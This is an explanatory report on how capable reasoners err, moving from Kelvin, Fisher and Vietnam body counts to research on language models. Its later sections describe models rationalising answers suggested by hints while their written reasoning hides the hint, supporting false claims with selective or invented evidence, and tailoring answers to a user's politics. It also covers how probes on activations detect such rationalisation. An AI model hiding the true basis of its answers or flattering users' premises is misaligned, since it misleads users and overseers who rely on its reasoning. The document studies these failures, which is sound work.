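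Kelvin's later revisions moved his estimate further from the Earth's true age. By the 1890s, experiments had shown that a typical basalt-like rock melts at around 1,200 °C, far below the roughly 3,900 °C he had assumed. Because his formula squares this temperature, the correction alone would have cut his estimate to about 10 million years. Pressure raises the melting point deep underground, and after allowing for this, Kelvin arrived close to the 24 million years that the American geologist Clarence King had calculated. By 1899, according to the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, Kelvin was giving a range of 20 to 40 million years and thought the lower end more likely. His first estimate was too low by a factor of about 46, and the revised figure of about 24 million years was too low by a factor of nearly 190.

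John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in 1894. Friends had sometimes asked him to criticise the calculation, and he had usually told them it was hopeless to expect an arithmetical error from Kelvin, so he examined the assumptions instead. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private, failed, and published his argument in Nature in 1895.

Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth by conduction, as it does through a solid block. Perry supposed that only a thin outer layer behaves this way, and that the hot material below it slowly circulates, or convects, which carries heat much faster. Convection keeps the interior well mixed, so heat from the centre can keep reaching the outer layer, and the temperature just below the surface still rises steeply with depth after a very long time.

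In the simplest version of Perry's model, the interior has a uniform temperature and loses heat at a rate proportional to it. The interior therefore cools exponentially, with a time constant of RL/3κ, where R is the Earth's radius, L is the thickness of the solid layer and κ is the thermal diffusivity. For a layer 50 kilometres thick, the time constant is about 3.4 billion years. With the modern values that England and colleagues use, the heat flow starts at 78 milliwatts per square metre and takes about 2.3 billion years to fall to 40, the bottom of their range for the present-day flow. In Kelvin's solid planet, with the same starting temperature, it would have fallen to about 8 by then.

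Perry had also suggested that solid rock might conduct heat better when hot. Kelvin concentrated on this in his reply, which Scientific American republished as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. He reported new measurements on five kinds of rock. As temperature rose, conductivity hardly changed in two of them and fell in the other three. He also pointed out an exaggeration in Perry's mathematics, which Perry had already corrected. Kelvin was right on both points, but neither affected the argument about convection.

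Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because tidal studies had shown that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid over a few hours and still flow over millions of years, and he reminded Kelvin of cobbler's wax. Kelvin liked to demonstrate that the wax looks solid but lets bullets sink through it over a year. He used this to explain how the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light, could be stiff and yet let planets pass through it. So he already understood the idea that would have corrected his estimate, but he did not apply it to the Earth.

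Most accounts instead blame Kelvin's assumption that there was no undiscovered source of heat. After 1903, physicists learned that radioactive elements in the Earth release a great deal of it. England and colleagues agree that the assumption was false but deny that it explains the error. Radioactivity produces about half the heat that now leaves the Earth, but it does so throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. In a solid Earth, only the heat from about the outer 100 kilometres could have reached the surface in 100 million years. Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation therefore barely changes his answer, whereas adding convection changes it enormously.

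The assumption about undiscovered heat did spoil his estimate for the Sun. Kelvin did not know about nuclear fusion, so he calculated that the Sun could have shone for no more than about 100 million years. His estimates for the Sun and the Earth seemed independent and roughly agreed, which strengthened his confidence in both. They agreed by coincidence, since they rested on different false premises.

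Kelvin's religion may also help explain why he was slow to reconsider his estimate of the Earth's age. The historian Leonard Wilson (2007) argues that Kelvin's theory of energy assumed a created universe, which Darwin's theory of natural selection challenged. Natural selection also seemed to need far more time than Kelvin allowed. However, an atheist who started from the same premises would have calculated the same age.

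Kelvin's ability was still useful to geology. England and colleagues credit the dispute with making geologists accept that the Earth has a finite age and try to calculate it. Geologists who disagreed with Kelvin often produced estimates that were at least as wrong as his. Hardly any geologists could follow Perry's mathematics, so nobody took up the one criticism that would have corrected Kelvin's estimate.

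### Fisher and lung cancer

Ronald Fisher did more than almost anyone to create modern statistics and was also a leading geneticist. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in England, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published large studies linking tobacco to lung cancer. *Research on smoking and lung cancer* (White, 1990) describes how controversy grew after Doll and Hill followed up with a long-term study of British doctors. In that study, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

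Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but denied that studies had shown why. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he gave two other explanations. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or some people might have genes that incline them both to smoke and to develop cancer. On the genetic theory, a smoker who gave up would not lower his risk of cancer, because he would still have the genes.

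Fisher looked for evidence in twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins only about half, so if genes affect smoking, identical twins should have more similar habits. In data on German men, 12 of 51 identical pairs (24 percent) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52 percent). Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher then obtained data on British twins, mostly women, some of whom had grown up apart. Of the identical pairs, 4 of the 27 who grew up apart differed in their smoking, similar to 5 of the 26 who grew up together.

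This was decent evidence that genes influence smoking, and later research has confirmed it. But the theory also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and Fisher had no data on that. In 2008, geneticists found a common variant linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly 30 percent, whereas heavy smokers among the British doctors died of it at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers.

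Fisher's other main argument was that if smoke causes cancer by touching the lungs, people who inhale it should get more cancer than people who don't. Doll and Hill had asked their patients about inhaling in the 1950 study, and Fisher obtained the original counts. He calculated that if male smokers who inhaled had been as likely to be cancer patients as non-inhalers who smoked the same amount, the study would have included about 445 inhalers with cancer. It had only 399. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Fisher remarked sarcastically that Doll and Hill should have told the world that inhaling prevents cancer.

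The argument is somewhat reasonable, because a failed prediction counts against a theory. But people may not report accurately how they inhale, and several later studies, including a large one in France, found more lung cancer among smokers who said they inhaled. Fisher's anomaly was also a difference of about 10 percent, which he weighed against a difference of several hundred percent between smokers and non-smokers.

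Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, found a way to test any such hidden cause without knowing what it was. *Smoking and lung cancer*, which Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues first published in 1959, showed that a hidden cause can produce a large difference in risk only if it is much more common among smokers than among non-smokers. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking itself has no effect, the hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

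To see why, suppose a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r, and call the share of smokers who carry it p and the share of non-smokers q. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then:

(1 + p(r − 1)) / (1 + q(r − 1))

This ratio cannot exceed p/q, however large r is. Suppose carriers have 20 times the risk of non-carriers, and the gene is present in every smoker and in one non-smoker in ten. The ratio is then 20 divided by 2.9, or about 6.9, so even this extreme gene would not explain a ninefold difference. To explain the difference for heavy smokers in the doctors' study, the gene would have to be about 24 times as common among them as among non-smokers, so no more than about 4 percent of non-smokers could carry it.

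Fisher's twin data fit this poorly. If nearly all heavy smokers carried the gene and almost no non-smokers did, identical twins should rarely have differed much in their smoking. In the two data sets combined, about a fifth of identical pairs differed, although some of those pairs were, for example, a cigar smoker and a cigarette smoker.

Genes also couldn't explain why lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, since a population's genes don't change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this is why researchers rejected the genetic theory in the 1950s. A study of identical twins who differed in their smoking would have tested the theory more directly, but nobody published one until 1996. That study found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked.

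Fisher replied that he had never expected genes to explain the increase. He thought smoking couldn't explain it either, because women had taken up cigarettes in large numbers while lung cancer was rising faster among men. He overlooked how long the disease takes to develop. Peto (1976), in a review of *The Biology of Cancer*, explains that risk rises with about the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so someone who has smoked for 40 years has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20. Women had started about 30 years later than men, and in the following decades their lung cancer rates rose steeply too.

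Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, argues that Fisher held on to this weak position, despite his skill as a statistician, because he was unwilling to examine all the evidence and tended to draw conclusions too early. Stolley adds that personal quarrels, Fisher's work as a consultant for the tobacco industry and his own smoking may have influenced him. British cigarette makers' joint research committee paid him as a consultant, and Salsburg (2001), in *The Lady Tasting Tea*, notes that photographs often show him with a pipe.

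Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, friends of Fisher who had worked with him, wrote in a 1963 memoir that people who blamed the fees had misjudged him. They thought he disliked puritanical campaigns of every kind, and conceded that the comfort he found in tobacco had perhaps swayed him. Their explanation replaces the financial motive with two others, so it does little to show that he judged the evidence impartially.

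A false premise could also explain much of Fisher's behaviour. He had spent decades teaching scientists that a correlation doesn't prove a cause, and that the way to find causes is to assign treatments at random. Nobody could randomly assign teenagers to smoke for 40 years. If he thought only such an experiment could settle the matter, he would have rejected the evidence even without a fee. Joseph Berkson, a prominent medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic, raised similar objections.

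Yet Fisher didn't apply this standard evenly. He wanted almost conclusive proof that smoking was harmful, but he found a few dozen pairs of twins enough to take the genetic theory seriously. In a 1957 letter, he recalled thinking about five years earlier that there was a good initial case for further investigation. Since then the evidence against cigarettes had grown much stronger, while he had become more hostile to it. We would expect this from motivated reasoning, although he could also have been annoyed by the publicity, which he called propaganda, or genuinely impressed by the figures on inhaling.

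We can't tell from this what Fisher would have believed if he hadn't smoked a pipe or been paid the fees. In the experiment on forensic experts, the researchers could answer that kind of question because they had assigned the experts to a side at random. Doll also smoked when he began his research, and he gave up when he saw the results. A smoker could therefore accept the evidence, but smoking may still have influenced Fisher.

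Fisher's criticism did some good. Morabia and Abel (2002) describe how epidemiologists turned his and Berkson's objections into two central ideas of their field, confounding and selection bias. A confounder is a hidden common cause like Fisher's gene, and researchers still use versions of Cornfield's calculation to work out how strong one would have to be to explain an observed link. But at the time, people had to decide what to do about smoking. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* quotes an American study group that in 1957 already considered the link proven beyond reasonable doubt. Cornfield and colleagues agreed that more research was worthwhile, but they objected to the idea that judgment should wait until all the evidence was in.

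### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no clear front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American leaders looked for other measures of progress. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, was especially keen on statistics. He had analysed bombing operations for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and later become president of the Ford Motor Company. After his first visit to Vietnam in 1962, he told a reporter that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning.

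General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. American planners called the moment when enemy losses would overtake replacements the "crossover point". This plan made it natural to count the enemy dead.

After a fight, a platoon or company was supposed to count the bodies and radio the number to its battalion. Each headquarters added up the reports and passed the total up, until the figures reached Saigon and then Washington. Often the troops couldn't search the ground safely, or the enemy had carried off its dead, so soldiers estimated the number from blood trails. Pilots and artillery observers guessed from a distance. Two units sometimes counted the same bodies. Guerrillas often wore no uniform, and Philip Caputo, a Marine officer, recalled a rule of thumb that any dead Vietnamese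 was Viet Cong.

These difficulties could have made the count too low as easily as too high, but officers had strong reasons to report a high one. A battalion commander usually had about six months in the job, and his superior's report on him could decide whether he was ever promoted again. Superiors compared units by their body counts, and some set targets. An officer who reported a low but honest number looked worse than a rival who had guessed generously, and there was rarely any way to check the rival's figure. A 1970 Army War College study described the ambitious commander, a type its participants knew well, who was briefly in his post, absorbed in producing good statistics and afraid of failing.

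In one operation between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. Its commander, Julian Ewell, was known for demanding high counts, and the Army then promoted him and gave him a larger command. The division explained that many guerrillas had been unarmed, or had died at night or under air attack, when troops couldn't collect their weapons. An Army inspector later concluded that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. If so, the pressure for high counts had led the division to count civilians as enemy soldiers, and may well have encouraged it to kill them.

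In the mid-1970s Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had become a political scientist, sent questionnaires about the system to the 173 Army generals who had held command posts in Vietnam, and about two-thirds replied. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reports that 61 percent thought the body counts were often inflated, and only 2 percent considered them a valid way to measure progress. One general called the count "a fake—totally worthless". Others blamed the intense interest McNamara and Westmoreland took in it.

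The generals answered after the war had gone badly, when it suited them to blame a civilian like McNamara. But many of them had commanded units that reported these numbers and had won promotion under the system, so their answers also reflected badly on themselves. The survey is good evidence that commanders distrusted the counts, though weaker evidence of how large the errors were, because few generals had ever counted bodies themselves.

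Estimates that try to correct the body count differ widely. American forces and their allies reported killing about 950,000 enemy soldiers between 1965 and 1974. Defense Department officials thought this figure was about 30 percent too high, which would leave 665,000. The historian Guenter Lewy suggested that a third of those might have been civilians, which would leave about 444,000. But in 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. That figure covers a longer period and includes deaths that no American could have counted, but it suggests that false reports and uncounted deaths may have partly offset each other, making the total more accurate than the individual reports.

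Even a perfectly accurate count would have been a poor measure of progress. In 1967 Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, examined a sample of fights from the previous year and found that the enemy had started the shooting in most of them. The enemy could therefore fight less whenever its losses became too heavy. Westmoreland's plan wrongly assumed that American troops could control the rate of those losses. About 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year, so its leaders could keep the war going for as long as they were willing to accept the losses. Goodhart's law explains why the count became unreliable once careers depended on it, but it doesn't explain why anyone thought the count would measure progress.

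The counts nevertheless influenced what leaders believed. In April 1967, Westmoreland told President Johnson that the crossover point had apparently been reached everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. That November he said publicly that the end of the war was coming into view. About ten weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities across South Vietnam. The attackers suffered heavy losses, but many Americans stopped believing official claims of progress.

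Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, had noticed earlier that the figures were inconsistent. If the enemy's forces were as small as the military estimated and its losses as high as reported, it should have been running out of soldiers, and it clearly wasn't. Adams concluded that the enemy had about twice as many men as the military thought. He could equally have concluded that the body counts were too high, since he couldn't tell from the inconsistency alone which figure was wrong.

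McNamara was more skeptical than his reputation for trusting numbers blindly suggests. In October 1966 he told Johnson that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon, and he later pressed for limits on the number of troops. His analysts also gave him reasons to doubt the strategy. But officers in the field still had to report body counts, and the public kept hearing them. The people best able to see the measure's flaws had little influence over the thousands who were rewarded according to it.

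### Nobel disease and the choice of cases

Sceptics jokingly use the term "Nobel disease" for the supposed tendency of Nobel prizewinners to adopt strange beliefs outside the field that made them famous. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Luc Montagnier, who shared a prize for discovering HIV, later claimed that DNA in water gives off signals that persist after extreme dilution. Brian Josephson, a physicist, has defended research on telepathy.

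The best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Nobel Peace Prize in 1962. In 1970 he published a popular book claiming that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds, and he soon claimed that it helped cancer patients as well. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported on 100 patients with terminal cancer to whom Cameron had given about 10 grams of vitamin C a day. They reported that these patients lived an average of 210 days after doctors judged them untreatable, while 1,000 earlier patients whose records they used for comparison lived an average of 50 days.

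That was a poor comparison, because Cameron had not assigned patients to the vitamin at random. A doctor who chooses whom to treat may pick people who have longer to live, or may judge them untreatable at an earlier stage of the disease. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic therefore ran a randomised trial in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the vitamin. The trial, published in 1979, covered 123 people with advanced cancer. Vitamin C made no difference, and half of each group died within about seven weeks.

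Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have damaged the immune defences that he believed the vitamin strengthened. The objection was fair, and the Mayo doctors tested it in a second trial, published in 1985. They gave vitamin C or a placebo to 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had not had chemotherapy, and again the vitamin did not help. Pauling then complained that the doctors had stopped the vitamin when patients' tumours grew, and he went on recommending it until he died in 1994.

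Neither trial tested injected vitamin C. Cameron had begun by giving the vitamin into a vein, which produces much higher levels in the blood than the capsules the Mayo doctors used, and small trials of injections have since had mixed results. Pauling was also partly right about colds. A 2013 review of the trials by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, found that regular vitamin C doesn't stop most people catching colds but shortens them by about 8 percent in adults. In a few small trials of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under heavy physical strain, it halved the number of colds. These benefits are modest compared with what Pauling had promised.

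Pauling's errors could have come from any of the three routes described at the start of this report. He started from a general theory that the right amounts of natural substances could cure many diseases. He had staked his reputation on vitamin C, took huge doses of it himself, and had founded an institute that depended on donations from people who believed in the vitamin. As with Fisher, we can't know what he would have thought without any one of these influences.

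The phrase "Nobel disease" also implies that winning the prize, or the ability that earned it, makes people more likely to hold strange beliefs. A list of examples can't show that. More than 600 people have won Nobel prizes in the sciences, so a dozen examples would be about 2 percent of them, and that figure would mean little without the rate among similar scientists who didn't win. The old survey of Mensa members had the same weakness.

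Fame makes the comparison even harder. When a retired chemist with no prizes takes up telepathy, no newspaper reports it. Suppose that, among 1,000 eminent scientists and 1,000 ordinary ones, 5 percent of the eminent and 20 percent of the ordinary cling to a badly mistaken theory. If historians wrote about half of the eminent cases but only one in a thousand of the ordinary ones, they would describe 25 eminent failures and probably no ordinary ones. A reader would conclude that eminence leads to error, although the eminent scientists went wrong only a quarter as often.

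We also choose cases with hindsight. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren insisted, against the opinion of most specialists, that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to prove that they could infect a healthy stomach. He and Warren shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. If they had been wrong, people would now cite Marshall as a clever man who couldn't give up a bad idea. Pauling's early work also included bold proposals that turned out to be right, such as his explanation of sickle-cell anaemia as a disease of a single molecule. The same confidence may have helped him make those proposals and later misled him.

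Kelvin, Fisher and the body count are in this section because they are known cases of error, so they don't show how often people of great ability are wrong, or whether other people are wrong more often. To find out, researchers have to choose the people and record their claims before anyone knows which claims are true.

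## Experiments on language models: premises, pressure and rewards

Researchers can't test what Fisher would have concluded without the tobacco fees, but they can ask a language model the same question with and without a reason to favour a particular answer, and see whether the answer changes.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to respond usefully to requests. Many recent models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Developers train these "reasoning models" partly by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. The extra text helps with such problems, but it isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. An experimenter can choose the premises in a question or add pressure towards one answer,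 while keeping everything else the same. Developers can also choose what to reward during training.

Experiments on language models can show whether a system that reasons well can still fail to check its premises, but they can't show why people make mistakes. When researchers say that a model has a "motive", they mean that its answers shift in a certain direction when the prompt changes, which can happen without the model wanting anything. The model has also learned from far more text than anyone could read, and from graded attempts at tasks, without the social or career pressures that people face. Since people wrote most of that text, a bias that looks human may be an imitation of biased writing.

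### Missing premises

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took 582 school-level word problems and removed from each a number needed to solve it. In one original problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model must work out how far he runs in a week. Without knowing how often he runs, nobody can work this out, and the right response is to point out the missing information.

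Most of the models did this less than half the time. The table shows five of them, with the average length of their responses in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that models process.

| Model | Pointed out the gap | Length when solvable | Length when a number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 56% | 348 | 838 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 55% | 156 | 103 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 212 | 202 |
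| OpenAI o3-mini (reasoning) | 24% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 17% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

Most of the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary ones and produced far more text. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but o1 did better than every ordinary model on these problems. The models also came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

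In about 96 percent of responses, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included doubts about whether the problem was solvable, typically by the second step. Yet the model usually went on to give an answer. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", it generated thousands of tokens and answered 2. Its errors therefore didn't come mainly from failing to detect that information was missing.

Fan and colleagues blame this habit on training that rewards long reasoning and correct answers but does little to reward stopping. To test whether another model could learn the habit, they trained a small ordinary model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The small model then wrote much longer answers and pointed out missing numbers less often. So a model can learn to do this from a few examples, though the experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 learned it.

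### False premises

A better way to test whether reasoning helps is to switch it on and off in the same model. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) did this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using six models and about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a mild question about whether the claim was true to a demand for an article citing evidence for it.

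This table shows how often each model disputed the false claims, averaged over the five kinds of request:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |

Reasoning helped every model, but even with it, the models left 26 to 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged. Some of the improvement may come from greater skepticism toward all claims, true or false, as in the research on news headlines. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B disputed more false claims but also agreed with fewer true ones (70 percent, down from 77). Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, improved by 12 points on true claims but hardly at all on false ones.

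All the models agreed with false claims more often when the request took the claim more firmly for granted. When the request did so most firmly, they failed to dispute 37 to 70 percent of false claims, even with reasoning on. Some of these failures may reflect compliance with the request, since a person who demands an article in favour of a claim is asking for advocacy, which a model can write without being wrong about the facts. A reader who takes the article for an honest review will still be misled.

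Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 43 percent, the reasoning left out contrary evidence, presented only favourable evidence or misrepresented the facts, and in about 12 percent it included invented evidence. Because the researchers read only failures, these percentages don't show how often reasoning goes wrong this way. The pattern resembles the woman who collects arguments for what she already wants to believe. The researchers suspect that models treat the user's assumption as a sign of the answer they want. Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so when they were wrong, they tended to sound more certain.

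Newer models still miss many false premises. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eleven models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, along with information about the user and the available items. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected about 60 percent of the flaws. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, detected 19 percent and often made up the missing facts.

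Once a model noticed a flaw, it could usually explain it. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying the causes of the flaws it had noticed. When the researchers gave the models 400 sound requests, the models wrongly objected to only about one in 200, so their objections weren't random.

The 60 percent figure probably makes the models look slightly worse than they are. On average, they noticed 77 percent of the flaws when a request depended on facts missing from the catalogue, but only 10 percent when the user had left out a preference needed to choose one item. In the second case, suggesting an item anyway may be reasonable, as it would be for a bookseller whose customer asks for a good novel.

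Chen and colleagues also sorted each reasoning model's responses into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. The models noticed more flaws as the reasoning grew longer, up to the seventh group. But a combined score for noticing a flaw, explaining it and handling it well peaked at 0.56 in the third group and fell to 0.30 in the group with the longest reasoning. The researchers call this an overthinking penalty. However, they didn't set the length of the reasoning, and a model may write more when a request is hard. They adjusted for the type of flaw and the length of the request, among other things, but difficulty can vary in ways these adjustments don't capture. The experiment that switched reasoning on and off is better evidence of the effect of reasoning, and it found a modest benefit.

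Peter Gostev, who works at the model-comparison company Arena, built a less formal test called BullshitBench from about 155 nonsensical questions. One is about how far a software team's indentation style, as opposed to the length of its variable names, explains how often it releases new versions. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models usually rejected such questions, while GPT and Gemini models went along with them about half the time. Models sometimes did worse at higher reasoning settings. Gostev often found that GPT-5.4's reasoning contained one line of doubt followed by about twenty paragraphs of trying to solve the problem, much like DeepSeek-R1's.

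According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Claude models then began to reject it more than 70 percent of the time, and later more than 90 percent. Competing models improved on other tests during this period without a similar change, so greater general ability doesn't seem to automatically make a model reject bad questions. Gostev guesses that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and too little for declining them. Whatever changed in Claude doesn't seem to help with every kind of false premise, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than its competitors on the flawed recommendation requests.

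None of these figures shows how often models accept false premises in everyday use. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the false-premise questions that earlier ones got wrong, so researchers write subtler questions. A test that every model passed would attract little interest, so published failure rates can stay high while models improve.

### Political motives

Researchers have also tried to create a motive in a model with the methods that work on people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four American political experiments, which originally had 8,558 participants, on ten models from five companies. The researchers gave each model the original information and questions and asked for numerical ratings.

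In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who knew they would have to justify their choice of political party moved towards their party's position. Others knew they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which made no difference to their views. In another experiment, people followed their party on oil drilling and immigration only after reading that the parties were sharply divided.

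The models didn't reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues ranked the versions of each experiment by people's support and by the models' support, then measured how well the two rankings matched. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Both extremes came from GPT-4o mini, which matched people moderately well on the energy law and poorly on oil drilling and immigration.

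Missing answers limit these results. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer so often that the researchers couldn't analyse it in any of the four experiments, and only three of the ten models answered enough questions in all of them. Many of the models were also small or already old. A more basic problem is that an ordinary model doesn't belong to a party, so asking it to justify its party membership may not have created a motive at all.

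People's opinions also matched their ratings of the arguments more closely than the models' did. In the two experiments that asked for both opinions and ratings, the match was 0.79 and 0.90 for people. For the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Pate and colleagues treat this as a sign that models are less consistent. But more consistency isn't necessarily better, because people may have rated an argument as strong because it supported what their party wanted.

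Experiments that give models a persona have had mixed results. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Saloni Dash and others, who assigned models traits such as a political affiliation and reported motivated reasoning similar to that of humans. But when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic descriptions and repeated an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, the models didn't respond as people had. Even when a persona does produce humanlike answers, they are hard to interpret. A model told to answer as a Republican may be imitating the answers its training text associates with Republicans, which isn't necessarily motivated reasoning.

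A model may also adapt to the politics of the person using it. In one test in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), users made their views on abortion clear and then asked about gun control. Of the systems tested, only Grok varied its answers on guns with those views. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.1 for strongly anti-abortion users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. The conversation had just drawn attention to the user's identity, so the test doesn't show how often this happens without such a cue.

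The four experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated did not include Kahan's experiment with the gun table, so their results don't show whether models that reason better are more politically biased.

### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

A simpler way to apply pressure is to suggest an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with and without a hint. Some hints attributed an answer to an expert, and others put it in a label that looked hidden and marked it as the correct choice. A third kind presented the answer as one the model had already given and asked it to explain why. This kind changed the models' answers most often. It puts the model in the position of Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who has to supply reasons for a conclusion that is already written down.

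Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response "motivated" if the model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the suggested one with it. If the model gave the suggested answer both times, they call the response "aligned". A reader who sees only the hinted response often can't tell whether it is motivated or aligned, because both kinds contain a plausible argument for the suggested answer and might not mention the hint.

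The researchers therefore looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a response would be motivated, and tested it on new questions. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

The probe could make useful predictions before the model had written any reasoning. Given a randomly chosen motivated response and a randomly chosen non-motivated one, it would rank them correctly 65 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. Guessing would give 50 percent. This early probe distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, another model, did after reading the full written reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

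Mirtaheri and Belkin could also often tell from the activations which answer the hint had suggested. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, they identified the suggested answer 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Their accuracy fell almost to the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent near the end. They think the model returns to the suggestion as it approaches its answer, although the written reasoning never mentions it.

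This is good evidence that some written reasoning is rationalisation, meaning that it justifies an answer that came from somewhere else, but weaker evidence that the model settles on the answer before it starts writing. The early probe was often wrong, and it may have worked partly by detecting that the model was unsure of a question, since an unsure model is probably easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probe uses help cause the behaviour.

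Following an expert's hint can be rational. A perfect reasoner who was unsure of the answer might well change her mind if a reliable expert disagreed, but she would know that her confidence came from the expert. Someone who reads the model's reasoning will think the argument alone produced the answer, and may count the expert and the model as two independent sources.

The hints changed fewer answers to algebra problems than to common-sense questions. Similarly, the forensic experts were less biased toward the side that hired them when the scoring left less room for judgment. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, switched to the suggested answer most often. We would expect the opposite if greater ability made reasoners easier to bias, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is inconclusive.

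### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often state falsehoods confidently because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right, for example, scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know.

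A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. At 10 percent confidence, a guess now scores −2.6 on average. For a penalty of k points, the average score is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k), so a test designer can use k to set how confident a model should be before it answers.

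Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can reliably answer 60. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right. If only correct answers count, the model that guesses wins by 64 to 60, although it has made 36 false statements and the other none. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses scores −44. Counting only correct answers therefore gives developers who want to top the ranking a reason to build models that guess.

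The penalty depends on a model being able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right, and a model that is mistakenly 90 percent sure will answer anyway. It also doesn't supply missing knowledge. But it removes a reason to guess when the model doesn't know the answer, which greater ability wouldn't do. A more able model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but under the usual scoring, guessing still gives it the best expected score wherever a gap remains.

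### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of a loophole

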